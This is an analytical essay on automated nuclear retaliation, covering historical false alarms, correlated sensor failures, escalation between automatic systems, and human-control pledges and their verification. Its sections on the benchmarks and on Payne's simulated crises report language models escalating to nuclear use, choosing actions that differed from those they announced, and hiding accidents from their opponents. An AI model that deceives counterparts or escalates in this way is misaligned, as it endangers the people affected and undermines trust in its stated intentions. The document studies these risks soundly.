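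The range is so wide because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, which leaves no data for calculating how often one would. The absence of such a war since 1960 is evidence against the top of the range. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be under 1 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would be about half, so the record is not enough to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent.

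A fully automatic system would launch whenever an alarm met its conditions, unless it broke down. Its risk of launching by mistake would therefore depend entirely on how often false alarms met those conditions. If the yearly risk with people in control really is 1 per cent, a machine with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would be an improvement even if it deterred nobody. But its designer would have to show that the risk was that low, even though the machine would rely on warning systems that have had several serious false alarms in two years.

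### Sensors that fail together

Requiring two sensors to agree cut false alarms from one night in 100 to one in 10,000 in the earlier example, where their errors were independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a computer they share, which affects both at once. They will then agree by mistake on about one night in 925:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108.

The shared computer accounts for nearly all of this. Adding a third sensor that feeds the same computer would change the rate to about one night in 1,000, which is hardly worth the money.

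This is roughly what happened in 1979 and 1980. The sensors were working properly, and the errors came from the equipment that processed their data or passed it on. The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data straight to all four main command posts, so officers could see that those sensors had detected nothing. The other sensors reported only through NORAD. If all the data had gone only through NORAD's computers, the other posts would have had much less reason to doubt the false warnings.

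The next table shows what three simple machines might have done in the four cases, assuming that the machines in the last two columns take their data directly from the sensors.

| False alarm | Launches on any report of an attack | Launches if radar and satellites agree | Launches on nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Yes | No warning satellites yet | No |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Yes | No | No |
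| Faulty chip, 1980 | Yes | No | No |
| Research rocket, 1995 | Yes, if one missile is enough | Possibly | No |

The word "possibly" is needed because a second sensor helps little when the rocket is real. A satellite would have correctly detected the heat of the Norwegian rocket's engines, and a radar would have correctly tracked its flight, but neither could have shown that it was carrying scientific instruments. Nor could they have shown that the Soviet launch of March 1980 was for training. In both cases people needed to know where the rocket was going and who had launched it or, for the Norwegian rocket, to have read the letter from the Norwegians.

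A trigger that responds to nuclear detonations, like Perimeter's, would have avoided all four mistakes. But its sensors have to be separate from the warning computers. On 3 June 1980 the faulty chip briefly made the Pentagon's screens show 220 missiles as having already hit their targets. According to GAO, the part of NORAD's system that received the simulated attack in 1979 also processed reports of nuclear explosions. An automatic system that relied on those reports might have launched if the exercise had included simulated explosions.

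### Knowing who did it

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but it may be unclear who is responsible. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who could be attacked by any of several countries and receives only an unreliable signal of which one did it. The paper is mainly concerned with cyberattacks, where this problem is common.

They found that a defender deters better by committing in advance to a plan for retaliation, which supports the general case for commitment. But the plan should not always involve more retaliation after every signal. As with the risk of accidents, a country is deterred by how much its own attack raises the danger. In this invented example, other countries attack fairly often and sometimes try to make their attacks look like country X's.

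| Signal | Chance if X attacks | Chance if X holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly X | 60% | 1% |
| Might be X | 20% | 25% |
| No sign of X | 20% | 74% |

If the defender retaliates only when the signal is clear, attacking raises X's chance of punishment by 59 percentage points. If the defender also retaliates when the signal is ambiguous, X faces an 80 per cent chance of punishment for attacking and a 26 per cent chance for not attacking, a difference of 54 points. The second policy deters X less, and under it the defender punishes X much more often for attacks X did not make.

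Baliga and his colleagues also found that better information can weaken deterrence. Fewer false alarms always help, but attackers may become bolder if a defender detects more attacks that it cannot trace to a culprit, or if it insists on too much certainty before it acts. When one country becomes more aggressive, it also becomes the obvious suspect, so others can attack with less fear of blame.

This suggests that a country should automate nuclear retaliation only for the clearest cases, if at all. If a machine were told to retaliate against the most likely culprit after any nuclear explosion, someone could start a war between two other countries by making one look responsible for an explosion in the other. But in the clearest cases, such as the launch of hundreds of missiles from one country's silos, an attacker would already expect people to retaliate.

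### Whether AI would reduce the errors

AI would probably reduce some of these errors. Messmer says it can recognize patterns faster than a person and analyse data more comprehensively, and Shanahan accepts that it could make detection and tracking more consistent. It also doesn't get tired. The Nuclear Museum quotes a Russian journalist who wrote that officers on warning duty could finish a shift so exhausted they couldn't feel their hands or feet.

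The important question for automatic retaliation is how large the reduction would be. A system that gives one serious false alarm in ten years would have to cut that rate by a factor of a hundred before its alarms were as likely to be real as false in peacetime. By the break-even rule, it would need the same improvement to justify launching on warning, even if it deterred every attack.

Better software probably would not have prevented the false alarms that actually happened, either. In 1960, a program trained on many radar echoes from the Moon would have recognized them, but the radar was new and there were no examples for training. In 1980, the fault was in a device that sent out the main computer's results, so a more intelligent main computer would not have helped. A program checking the outgoing messages might well have detected that the numbers were nonsense, as the officers did. In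 1995, software could have matched the rocket to the scientists' notice if someone had entered that notice.

The simulated attack of 1979 is the most worrying case for AI. There have been no nuclear missile attacks, so a program that learns from examples would have to learn what one looks like from simulations. Its designers would train it on data like that on NORAD's screens that night, so it would presumably have reported an attack with great confidence. NORAD's staff could tell the alarm was false because the other sensors had detected nothing, which a much simpler program could have checked.

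Messmer names the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles. A program might learn from years of peacetime data that certain radar signals do not indicate an attack, then receive the same signals in a crisis, when the other side has dispersed its forces and begun jamming the radars. Its peacetime error rate would be a poor guide to its error rate in a crisis, when its alarms would matter most.

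New systems also tend to fail in new ways. The Greenland radar was new in 1960, the computers that went wrong in 1979 and 1980 were part of an upgrade NORAD had not finished, and Petrov's satellites had only recently entered service. GAO found that the upgraded American system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Several years after the repairs, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring. AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than the equipment it replaced, but it would probably make the most mistakes in its first years.

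Shanahan worries that a small error in one AI model could affect others connected to it, and that an adversary could cause such errors deliberately. Sharing a model creates the same problem as sharing a computer. If the same company's model, trained on the same simulations, interpreted both the satellite data and the radar data, the two sensors might agree because the model had made the same mistake twice. Keeping the two sensors independent would require different programs, different training data and preferably different people, but governments buying software are usually under pressure to do the opposite.

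AI could still be useful for checking an alarm. A program could compare a reported launch with notices of tests and space launches, look for signs that the data came from an exercise, and alert the duty officer within seconds to anything that did not fit. If it made a mistake, the officer would be no worse informed than before, provided he or she did not trust it too much. Hays quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

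## How large an automatic response is, and what happens when two systems meet

A machine that never mistook a false alarm for an attack could still do terrible harm by responding too strongly to a real attack. The self-driving car with no cancel button would take the whole family home over a single shove, because the parent set it to turn round if there was a fight, without specifying how serious the fight had to be.

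Automatic threats are prone to this because the designer must choose the response before anyone knows what the attack will be. A designer who wants to leave no loopholes will also write a broad trigger, which small or ambiguous acts can meet. In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, for example, a Russian computer would use a nuclear weapon if NATO merely deployed strike aircraft.

Nuclear threats are also so large that they can deter even an attacker who doubts they will be carried out. An automatic system is supposed to remove that doubt, and if the attacker is almost sure of retaliation, a punishment only slightly larger than the gain is enough. A government that automates an all-out response therefore threatens far more destruction than it needs to, at least to deter small attacks.

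### A limited strike that meets the condition

Suppose a country has a machine that launches all 400 of its missiles if an enemy nuclear weapon explodes on its territory. During a conventional war, the enemy fires one small nuclear warhead at a remote air base, killing 300 people, and offers a ceasefire. The sensors correctly detect the explosion, so the machine launches all 400 missiles. The enemy's submarines survive and launch a similar attack in return.

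The next table compares this with what a person might have done. It counts the air base as a loss of 1 and an all-out war as a loss of 1,000. The probabilities are invented.

| Response to the strike | Chance of all-out war | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear response | 5% | 51 |
| One warhead at a similar base | 15% | 151 |
| All 400 missiles | 100% | 1,001 |

A president might reasonably choose either of the first two. The table leaves out any effect on later strikes, which could justify answering with one warhead. It is hard to think of a reason for launching all 400 missiles, except that the country had promised to.

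The threat might have prevented the strike if the enemy had believed it. But the enemy may have suspected a secret override, or assumed that one warhead fired at a remote base would not trigger retaliation. Or an officer may have fired without permission.

The designer could instead give the machine a schedule that matches its response to the size of the attack, from one warhead for one warhead up to the whole arsenal. But sensors that register the first explosion cannot show whether it is the only one or the first of 300. The machine has to wait to find out, and it may lose missiles in the meantime. An enemy that knows the schedule can also work out what it would lose in return for each attack. If destroying the air base is worth more to the enemy than the base it would lose, it can go ahead.

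### When both sides commit

In the two-move game, only the defender had a machine. If both sides can have one, the game becomes chicken. Suppose countries A and B claim the same island, and each can switch on a machine that will attack unless the other gives up its claim. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B can still back down | B has committed |
|---|---|---|
| A can still back down | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |
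| A has committed | +5, −5 | −100, −100 |

If neither commits, they compromise. If A commits and B knows it, B loses 5 by giving up the island and 100 by committing as well, so it gives up the island. The same is true with the roles reversed, so each side wants to commit first.

The danger comes when neither government can see whether the other has committed. Let *q* be the chance, as A sees it, that B has already committed. Committing is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 100*q* to A, and not committing is worth −5*q*, so committing is better if *q* is below 5 per cent. If each government puts the chance at 4 per cent, both will switch on their machines, each wrongly believing that the other probably has not. A government that fears losing the race also has a reason to switch its machine on before engineers have finished testing it.

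Disaster is certain once both machines are on, because their red lines are incompatible. In a simpler example, A's machine attacks if B's warships enter a strait, and B's machine attacks if those ships have not passed through it by Friday. The ships will either go through or not, so one of the machines will attack by Friday at the latest. This requires no error in either machine, and both governments may be desperate to call it off.

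Two machines that respond only to a nuclear attack do not have this problem, since neither condition is met unless someone attacks. But a mistake by either would set off the other. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of launching by mistake, the chance of a war over 40 years is nearly 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for one machine.

### Machines that react to each other quickly

Two automatic systems can also drive each other to an outcome that neither designer intended. Suppose country A's computer keeps its forces one alert level above country B's, while B's computer matches A's level. Either rule would be harmless against a country whose alert level stayed fixed. But if both countries start at level one and the computers take turns adjusting, with one adjustment every ten seconds, both countries will be at level five after 80 seconds, even though neither has done anything hostile.

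People who worry about this sometimes speak of "flash wars", a term CSIS mentions. The term recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within an hour. Investors were already nervous about a debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m., according to the regulators' report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the trader could have managed the sale personally but chose to use a program.

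The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, it would aim to sell 9,000 in the next. If other programs then bought and resold those contracts until the volume reached 200,000, it would aim to sell 18,000. The rule was sensible on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but on this day many buyers withdrew from the market. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* reports that some securities traded at absurd prices as a result.

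The flash crash shows how a rule can fail by omitting something any person would have considered, in this case the price. It is a weaker guide to how fast a nuclear war might start, because trading programs can react to one another many times a second, whereas a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Two systems triggered by nuclear explosions would react to each other only a few times before there was little left to launch. The comparison fits alert levels, air defences and drones better, because these could go through many rounds of reaction before anyone noticed.

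A market crash is also much easier to repair than a missile strike, which a government can't cancel afterwards. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

A wargame gives more direct, though still limited, evidence about weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a game in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, which is a small-scale version of throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. If both sides do this, their weapons will have the most autonomy when the crisis is at its worst.

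RAND also suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because sinking a ship with sailors on board is more likely to start a war than sinking an empty one. Killing American soldiers in West Berlin would have carried a similar risk. If crewed systems do deter better, replacing people with machines can make a threat less credible.

RAND calls its report exploratory. The machines in the game were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what the organizers expected machines to do. The game shows a way escalation could happen, but not how often it would. It also did not involve automatic nuclear retaliation.

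Fast systems may also make a war harder to end. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The American think tank CNAS (2021) warns that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, they may lose control of escalation and struggle to stop the fighting. Two governments that had agreed to a ceasefire would then still have to make their systems stop firing.

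### Fixed rules and learned judgement

The machines in these examples follow fixed rules. An engineer can check these rules in advance, but they go wrong in situations nobody thought of.

A learned decision-maker, such as a language model, instead bases its response on patterns in its training text and feedback. It might not launch 400 warheads in response to the one that struck the air base. But a system that can decide not to retaliate has the same weakness as a leader who can, because an adversary might hope to dissuade it.

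Current models are also inconsistent in their judgement. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on imaginary crises, each with five possible responses ranging from no escalation to nuclear use, and put every question to them five times. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of these questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers.

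Some of this inconsistency comes from a setting that adds randomness to the answers, which an engineer could turn down. The answers would still depend on details of the question. For three of the eight models, adding two sentences that raised the danger to the state and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of nuclear threats or strikes, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The most consistent model in these crises, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not imply restraint.

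Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may respond differently depending on the language of the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a ten-round game in which the researchers fixed the first nine rounds, made launching nuclear weapons the best final move, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

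### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play in pairs as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had made theirs. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

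Payne measured how high each model climbed on this ladder, how often its actions matched its announcements, and how well it predicted its opponent. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model, but the last column includes them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
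| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The figure of 95 per cent featured prominently in press accounts has more than one meaning. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for the share of games with at least one tactical nuclear strike. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also apply it to games in which at least one side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In Payne's paper, at least one side made such signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95 per cent. The paper also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games.

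This second figure may be too high because Payne counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, and two of the higher steps are threats against cities rather than strikes. He also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and, as the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out, caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme both times, and only Gemini chose an all-out attack deliberately.

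Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game Claude, well ahead with one turn left, interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier caution as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. A government that tested a learned system only in calm conditions could make a similar mistake.

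However, the deadline games also had different stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would destroy the regime. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. The game also stopped at the deadline, so a model that used nuclear weapons on the last turn faced no consequences.

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent chose a milder action on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents did so when nobody had threatened them. For tactical nuclear use, Payne's main text puts the figure at 18 per cent and an appendix at 14 per cent. (His short article *Shall we play a game?* (2026) says 25 per cent, which in the paper is the figure for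 all nuclear-level actions.)

Credible threats on both sides did not reliably keep the peace either. The two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible, yet they went nuclear by the fourth turn and their game was over by the seventh. The copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, but the contrast fits the chicken table, where a credible threat helps only if the other side has not made one too.

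The models' handling of accidents may matter most for what would happen if two learned systems met. Each model was told when its own action was an accident, and the instructions prompted it to consider telling its opponent. No model explicitly did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. People have sometimes communicated better about such errors, as when Brezhnev wrote to Carter about the false alarm of 1979.

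### What simulated play cannot show

Panda and Reddie argue that such games produce data about language models, not about people. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models have much less text to learn from about how to accept defeat or stop a war halfway.

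Payne's game also rewarded forceful actions with territory. None of the models chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The models may have learned in training to avoid these options, or conceding may just have been a poor way to win this game. An experiment that gave equal rewards for a negotiated peace would help distinguish these explanations.

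The games also don't provide a probability of nuclear war. Only 21 were played, and nothing indicated to the models that real people would die. Companies have since released newer versions of all three models, which may behave differently. Payne himself says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

The games also did not test an unstoppable commitment to retaliate, because the models could choose any action on every turn. This made them more like replacement leaders than doomsday machines. The games do give a government reason to doubt that replacing its leaders with language models would make a crisis calmer.

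### Ways to limit the response

A government that still wanted automatic retaliation could limit the damage it might do, but most limits also give an attacker some hope of escaping punishment. In the worked example, the attacker stands to gain 10 and does not attack if the chance of retaliation is above about 9 per cent.

**Smaller responses.** If retaliation left the attacker 20 down instead of 100, its chance would have to be above 33 per cent to deter an attack. This higher threshold matters little if the attacker is nearly certain that the machine will respond. A smaller response may even be more credible, because people find it easier to believe in than one that would end the world. But it would not deter attackers with enough to gain. The punishment in this example takes 30 from the attacker, so one who expected to gain 50 would still come out ahead. A small response sent by mistake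 would also do much less harm, unless the other side had a machine that responded to any explosion with its full arsenal.

A day's delay would give people time to find out whether the alarm was false or the strike was limited. The delay helps only if a person or a further sensor check can still stop the response. If a person can stop it, the attacker may hope to be spared after a real attack, but in the worked example it would have to be about 91 per cent sure of being spared before attacking. A delay also gives the attacker time to find and destroy the machine.

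The machine could switch itself off every three days unless officials renewed its authority, so that nobody could leave it on by accident after a crisis. But officials would then have to decide again every three days, and an adversary could pressure them before each decision. An attacker who knew the timetable could also wait for a lapse. The government could keep the timetable secret, but the adversary would then be less sure that the machine was on. The countdown would also have to stop if the leaders lost contact. Otherwise an attacker could kill them, wait three days before firing its remaining missiles, and face no automatic response.

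**Activation only in a crisis.** A machine that is on for two weeks a year can make a mistake during only about 4 per cent of the time that an always-on machine can. Even if false alarms are ten times as frequent in those two weeks, the yearly risk is only 38 per cent as high. But the government gives up automatic protection against a surprise attack in peacetime. It also gives the adversary a reason to attack before the machine is on, and if both sides have the same plan, they will race to commit first when a crisis begins.

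A system that waits for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates avoids most false alarms, but an attacker may hope to destroy the missiles or the system itself in the first salvo. Waiting for an explosion would not have prevented the disaster over the air base, because there really was an explosion there. Perimeter also required the communication lines to the leadership to be dead. That condition would have prevented the disaster, since one warhead at a remote base would not have cut those lines.

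A government could combine these limits, but each one would further reduce the credibility of its threat. Suppose that delay, expiry, crisis-only activation and a detonation trigger each leave a 70 per cent chance that retaliation will go ahead, and that these chances are independent. The chance of retaliation is then 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, which is above the 9 per cent needed to deter the attacker in the worked example. But if the government also chose the smaller response, deterrence would require a 33 per cent chance, and the attacker would attack.

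## Pledges to keep nuclear decisions human

A government can limit its own retaliation system privately, but several nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. None of these promises is a treaty, and no inspectors check whether governments keep them.

### What governments have promised

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised that the United States would "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, quotes the promise in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

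A national commission on AI had recommended limits in 2021, but Chris McGuire, another former official in the same conversation, recalls that a public promise still seemed odd when he suggested it. Defence officials couldn't see why anyone would let AI make the decision. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

Britain and France adopted versions of the promise the same year. In a joint United Nations working paper that Shanahan quotes, they and the United States promised "human control and involvement" for much the same actions, without mentioning AI. The State Department put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

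China followed in November 2024, after a couple of years of American effort, but Russia has not. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but he considers having the same sentence in both accounts a win. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that it was "a valuable first step".

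In the defence authorization act of December 2024, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The act states this as policy but does not impose a ban. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous system without meaningful human control to launch nuclear weapons, but it lapsed.

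In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. According to Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, it calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and says AI must not start a strike on its own. The site reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that these states objected that its vague language could restrict military development. Four of them had already promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so they presumably did not object to that part. But "command systems" is a much broader term, and could include warning and communications software that they want to improve with AI.

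### The Shenzhen declaration

On 11 November 2026, Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were trying to agree on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. The newspaper's sources said that officials had also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. Trump, Xi and Putin held a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November.

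The leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a statement against nuclear war that did not mention AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A summary by the Russian state agency TASS, *Putin, Trump, Xi adopt Peace Declaration*, lists the same four points.

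Trump said at the summit that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). But the three governments announced no arms-control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has always rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February.

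AI did come up when Trump and Xi met separately that day. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the Trump administration's clearest recent statement on the subject, and it covers more than nuclear weapons. But Bessent was answering a question in a television interview, and he does not run the armed forces.

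Xi's own reported words were more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, which could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The two governments can discuss it through an AI safety channel, which Trump and Xi had agreed in September to create, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

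### What "human control" allows

The pledges differ in scope. The next table gives one reading of the 2022 American pledge and the shorter one that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024.

| Arrangement | American wording, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software interprets warning data and nobody checks it | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Software recommends one response and the president approves it | Probably allowed | Allowed |
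| Officers receive launch authority in advance (predelegation) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sensors pass launch authority to a crew (semi-automatic) | Unclear | Allowed |
| A machine launches a response that the president chose in advance | Ruled out | Arguable |
| A machine launches unless someone stops it | Ruled out | Arguable |

The word "informing" makes the American sentence broader, because a warning system informs the president's decision. But someone has to decide which actions are "critical", and an officer who approves whatever the screen shows still counts as being in the loop. McGuire says it is badly wrong to summarize the policy as "no AI" in nuclear command and control. He expects AI to be hugely useful for early warning, as long as the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

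The 2024 sentence covers only that decision. A president who had ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would satisfy it. Bessent's word "involved" may require even less, since a person can be involved in a decision without having the power to prevent it. To guard against hidden influence, Shanahan proposes that American leaders at least insist on knowing whether anyone used generative AI, the kind that writes text, in assessments that support nuclear options.

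Russia could accept the 2024 sentence and keep Perimeter as Podvig describes it, because a crew would make the final decision. The American sentence might be harder to accept, because a machine takes a critical step without a person when sensors and dead communication lines give the crew authority to launch.

A government with a fully automatic system could argue that its leader made the decision when switching it on. Lowther and McGiffin could say the same of a president who, soon after an election, chooses responses to hypothetical attacks. To close this loophole, a pledge would have to specify when the person must decide. For example, governments could promise not to launch unless a person has seen the evidence of a particular attack and then decided to respond to it.

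It is also unclear whether a pledge applies after a nuclear war has begun. McGuire says that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but that once they are flying in either direction, "all bets are off". He suspects that AI might then make many decisions, possibly including some about nuclear use. Automatic retaliation by definition responds to someone else's attack, so if governments understood their pledges this way, a machine that waited for a nuclear explosion before launching might not break them. The American sentence begins "In all cases", which seems to exclude that reading.

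Carrying out a human decision can raise the same problem. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack their own targets. He says no American nuclear weapon works this way now. McGuire would support a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems because he thinks it may be worth more than the small military advantage they would bring.

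### What a pledge costs

If an adversary believes a pledge, it no longer has to worry about automatic retaliation that no one can stop. How much the pledging state loses as a result depends on who or what else would retaliate.

Suppose, as before, that an attacker sees a 95 per cent chance of killing a country's leaders in a first strike, and a 30 per cent chance that a crew in a bunker would then launch. Suppose also that a fully automatic system would work 95 per cent of the time, and that another country, which has submarines at sea and officers who could give them orders, would have a 60 per cent chance of retaliating. A 9 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker in the worked example, but it takes a 55 per cent chance to deter the one who fears being struck first.

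| Who or what would retaliate | Chance of retaliation | Attacker in the worked example | Attacker who fears being struck first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines and surviving officers | 60% | Deterred | Deterred |
| Leaders only | 5% | Attacks | Attacks |
| Leaders, or a crew if they die | 34% | Deterred | Attacks |
| Leaders, or a machine if they die | 95% | Deterred | Deterred |

The country with submarines can promise not to automate and still deter both attackers. It should keep the promise even if its rival does not. In the earlier example, two machines, each with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of launching by mistake, created a nearly 8 per cent risk of war over 40 years. If only one country gives up its machine, the risk falls to about 4 per cent. Arms reductions are usually harder, because a country that gives up missiles when its rival does not may leave itself weaker.

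For a country that fears decapitation, how much a pledge weakens deterrence depends on its wording. A pledge that allows authority to pass to a crew in a bunker leaves the chance of retaliation at 34 per cent, which still deters the attacker in the worked example. A pledge that also ruled out this transfer would cut the chance to 5 per cent, and neither attacker would be deterred. According to ChinaTalk's introduction, the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. This overstates Russia's need, since a semi-automatic system may be enough, but Russia clearly has more to lose from a strict pledge.

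Russian leaders therefore have a reason to prefer a vague text or none at all. That may be why the Shenzhen declaration did not mention AI, but there are other possible explanations. McGuire says Chinese officials are rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy.

### Breaking a pledge in a crisis

A country that fears decapitation has the strongest reason to break its pledge when it thinks a strike is coming. But if it secretly switches on a machine to retaliate automatically, the attacker will not know and will not be deterred. If it announces the machine, it reveals that it has broken its pledge, and the attacker may hurry to strike before the machine is ready.

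A pledge against automatic retaliation is easier to keep than a promise not to build extra missiles, because there is less to gain from breaking it secretly. A hidden missile is still useful in a war, whereas a hidden retaliation machine carries the full risk of a mistaken launch without deterring anyone.

However, some reasons for automating retaliation don't depend on anyone else knowing about it. Leaders might want a secret backup so that they can wait during an alarm without worrying that their deaths would prevent retaliation. They might also want to launch missiles from silos faster than a person could decide, before the missiles are destroyed. A government with either motive could break its pledge in secret, and these are the violations inspectors would most need to find.

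A country with survivable forces might break its pledge if it stopped trusting those forces to survive an attack. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could weaken confidence in a country's ability to retaliate. Such a country might also want to delegate retaliation to a machine to make its threat to retaliate on behalf of an ally more believable. Submarines would not help much with that, because the adversary doubts that the leader would be willing to retaliate.

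Trusting a rival's pledge can also make a government more tempted to break its own. In the dispute over the island, committing first was worthwhile only if there was less than a 5 per cent chance that the other side had already committed. A government that believes its rival has kept a promise not to automate will consider that chance very low, so it may think it can switch on its machine and win.

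### Checking a promise about software

The pledges are hard to verify because a satellite that can photograph a missile silo cannot show what program is running in a bunker. Inspectors who read the program could not be sure that engineers would leave it unchanged after the inspection. Vaddi says that making the pledges meaningful would require understanding how each country is integrating AI into its armed forces, which is a closely guarded secret.

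Some proposals therefore focus on equipment instead of code. Pravda.Ru describes a plan to physically separate launch systems from the networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence data would reach command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let information pass in one direction. Such a device can have a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. The plan also calls for human operators, analogue fuses and two-key mechanical locks.

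The diode would not prevent an automatic launch by itself. A launch signal from the AI would travel towards the command centre, which is the direction the diode allows. The useful safeguard is the gap after it, where a person has to read the information and two people have to turn keys. An inspector could examine that gap without reading any secret code, and it would be harder to change overnight than a program would. (It would not be impossible, since a small motor can turn a key.)

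The gap would also have to be in the right place. Perimeter's command rockets broadcast launch orders directly to the silos, so keys at an ordinary command post would not prevent a launch if the rockets bypassed it. Inspectors would therefore need to see the controls in the reserve bunker. Russia would be very reluctant to show them, because an attacker who knew where the bunker was and how it worked could try to destroy it first.

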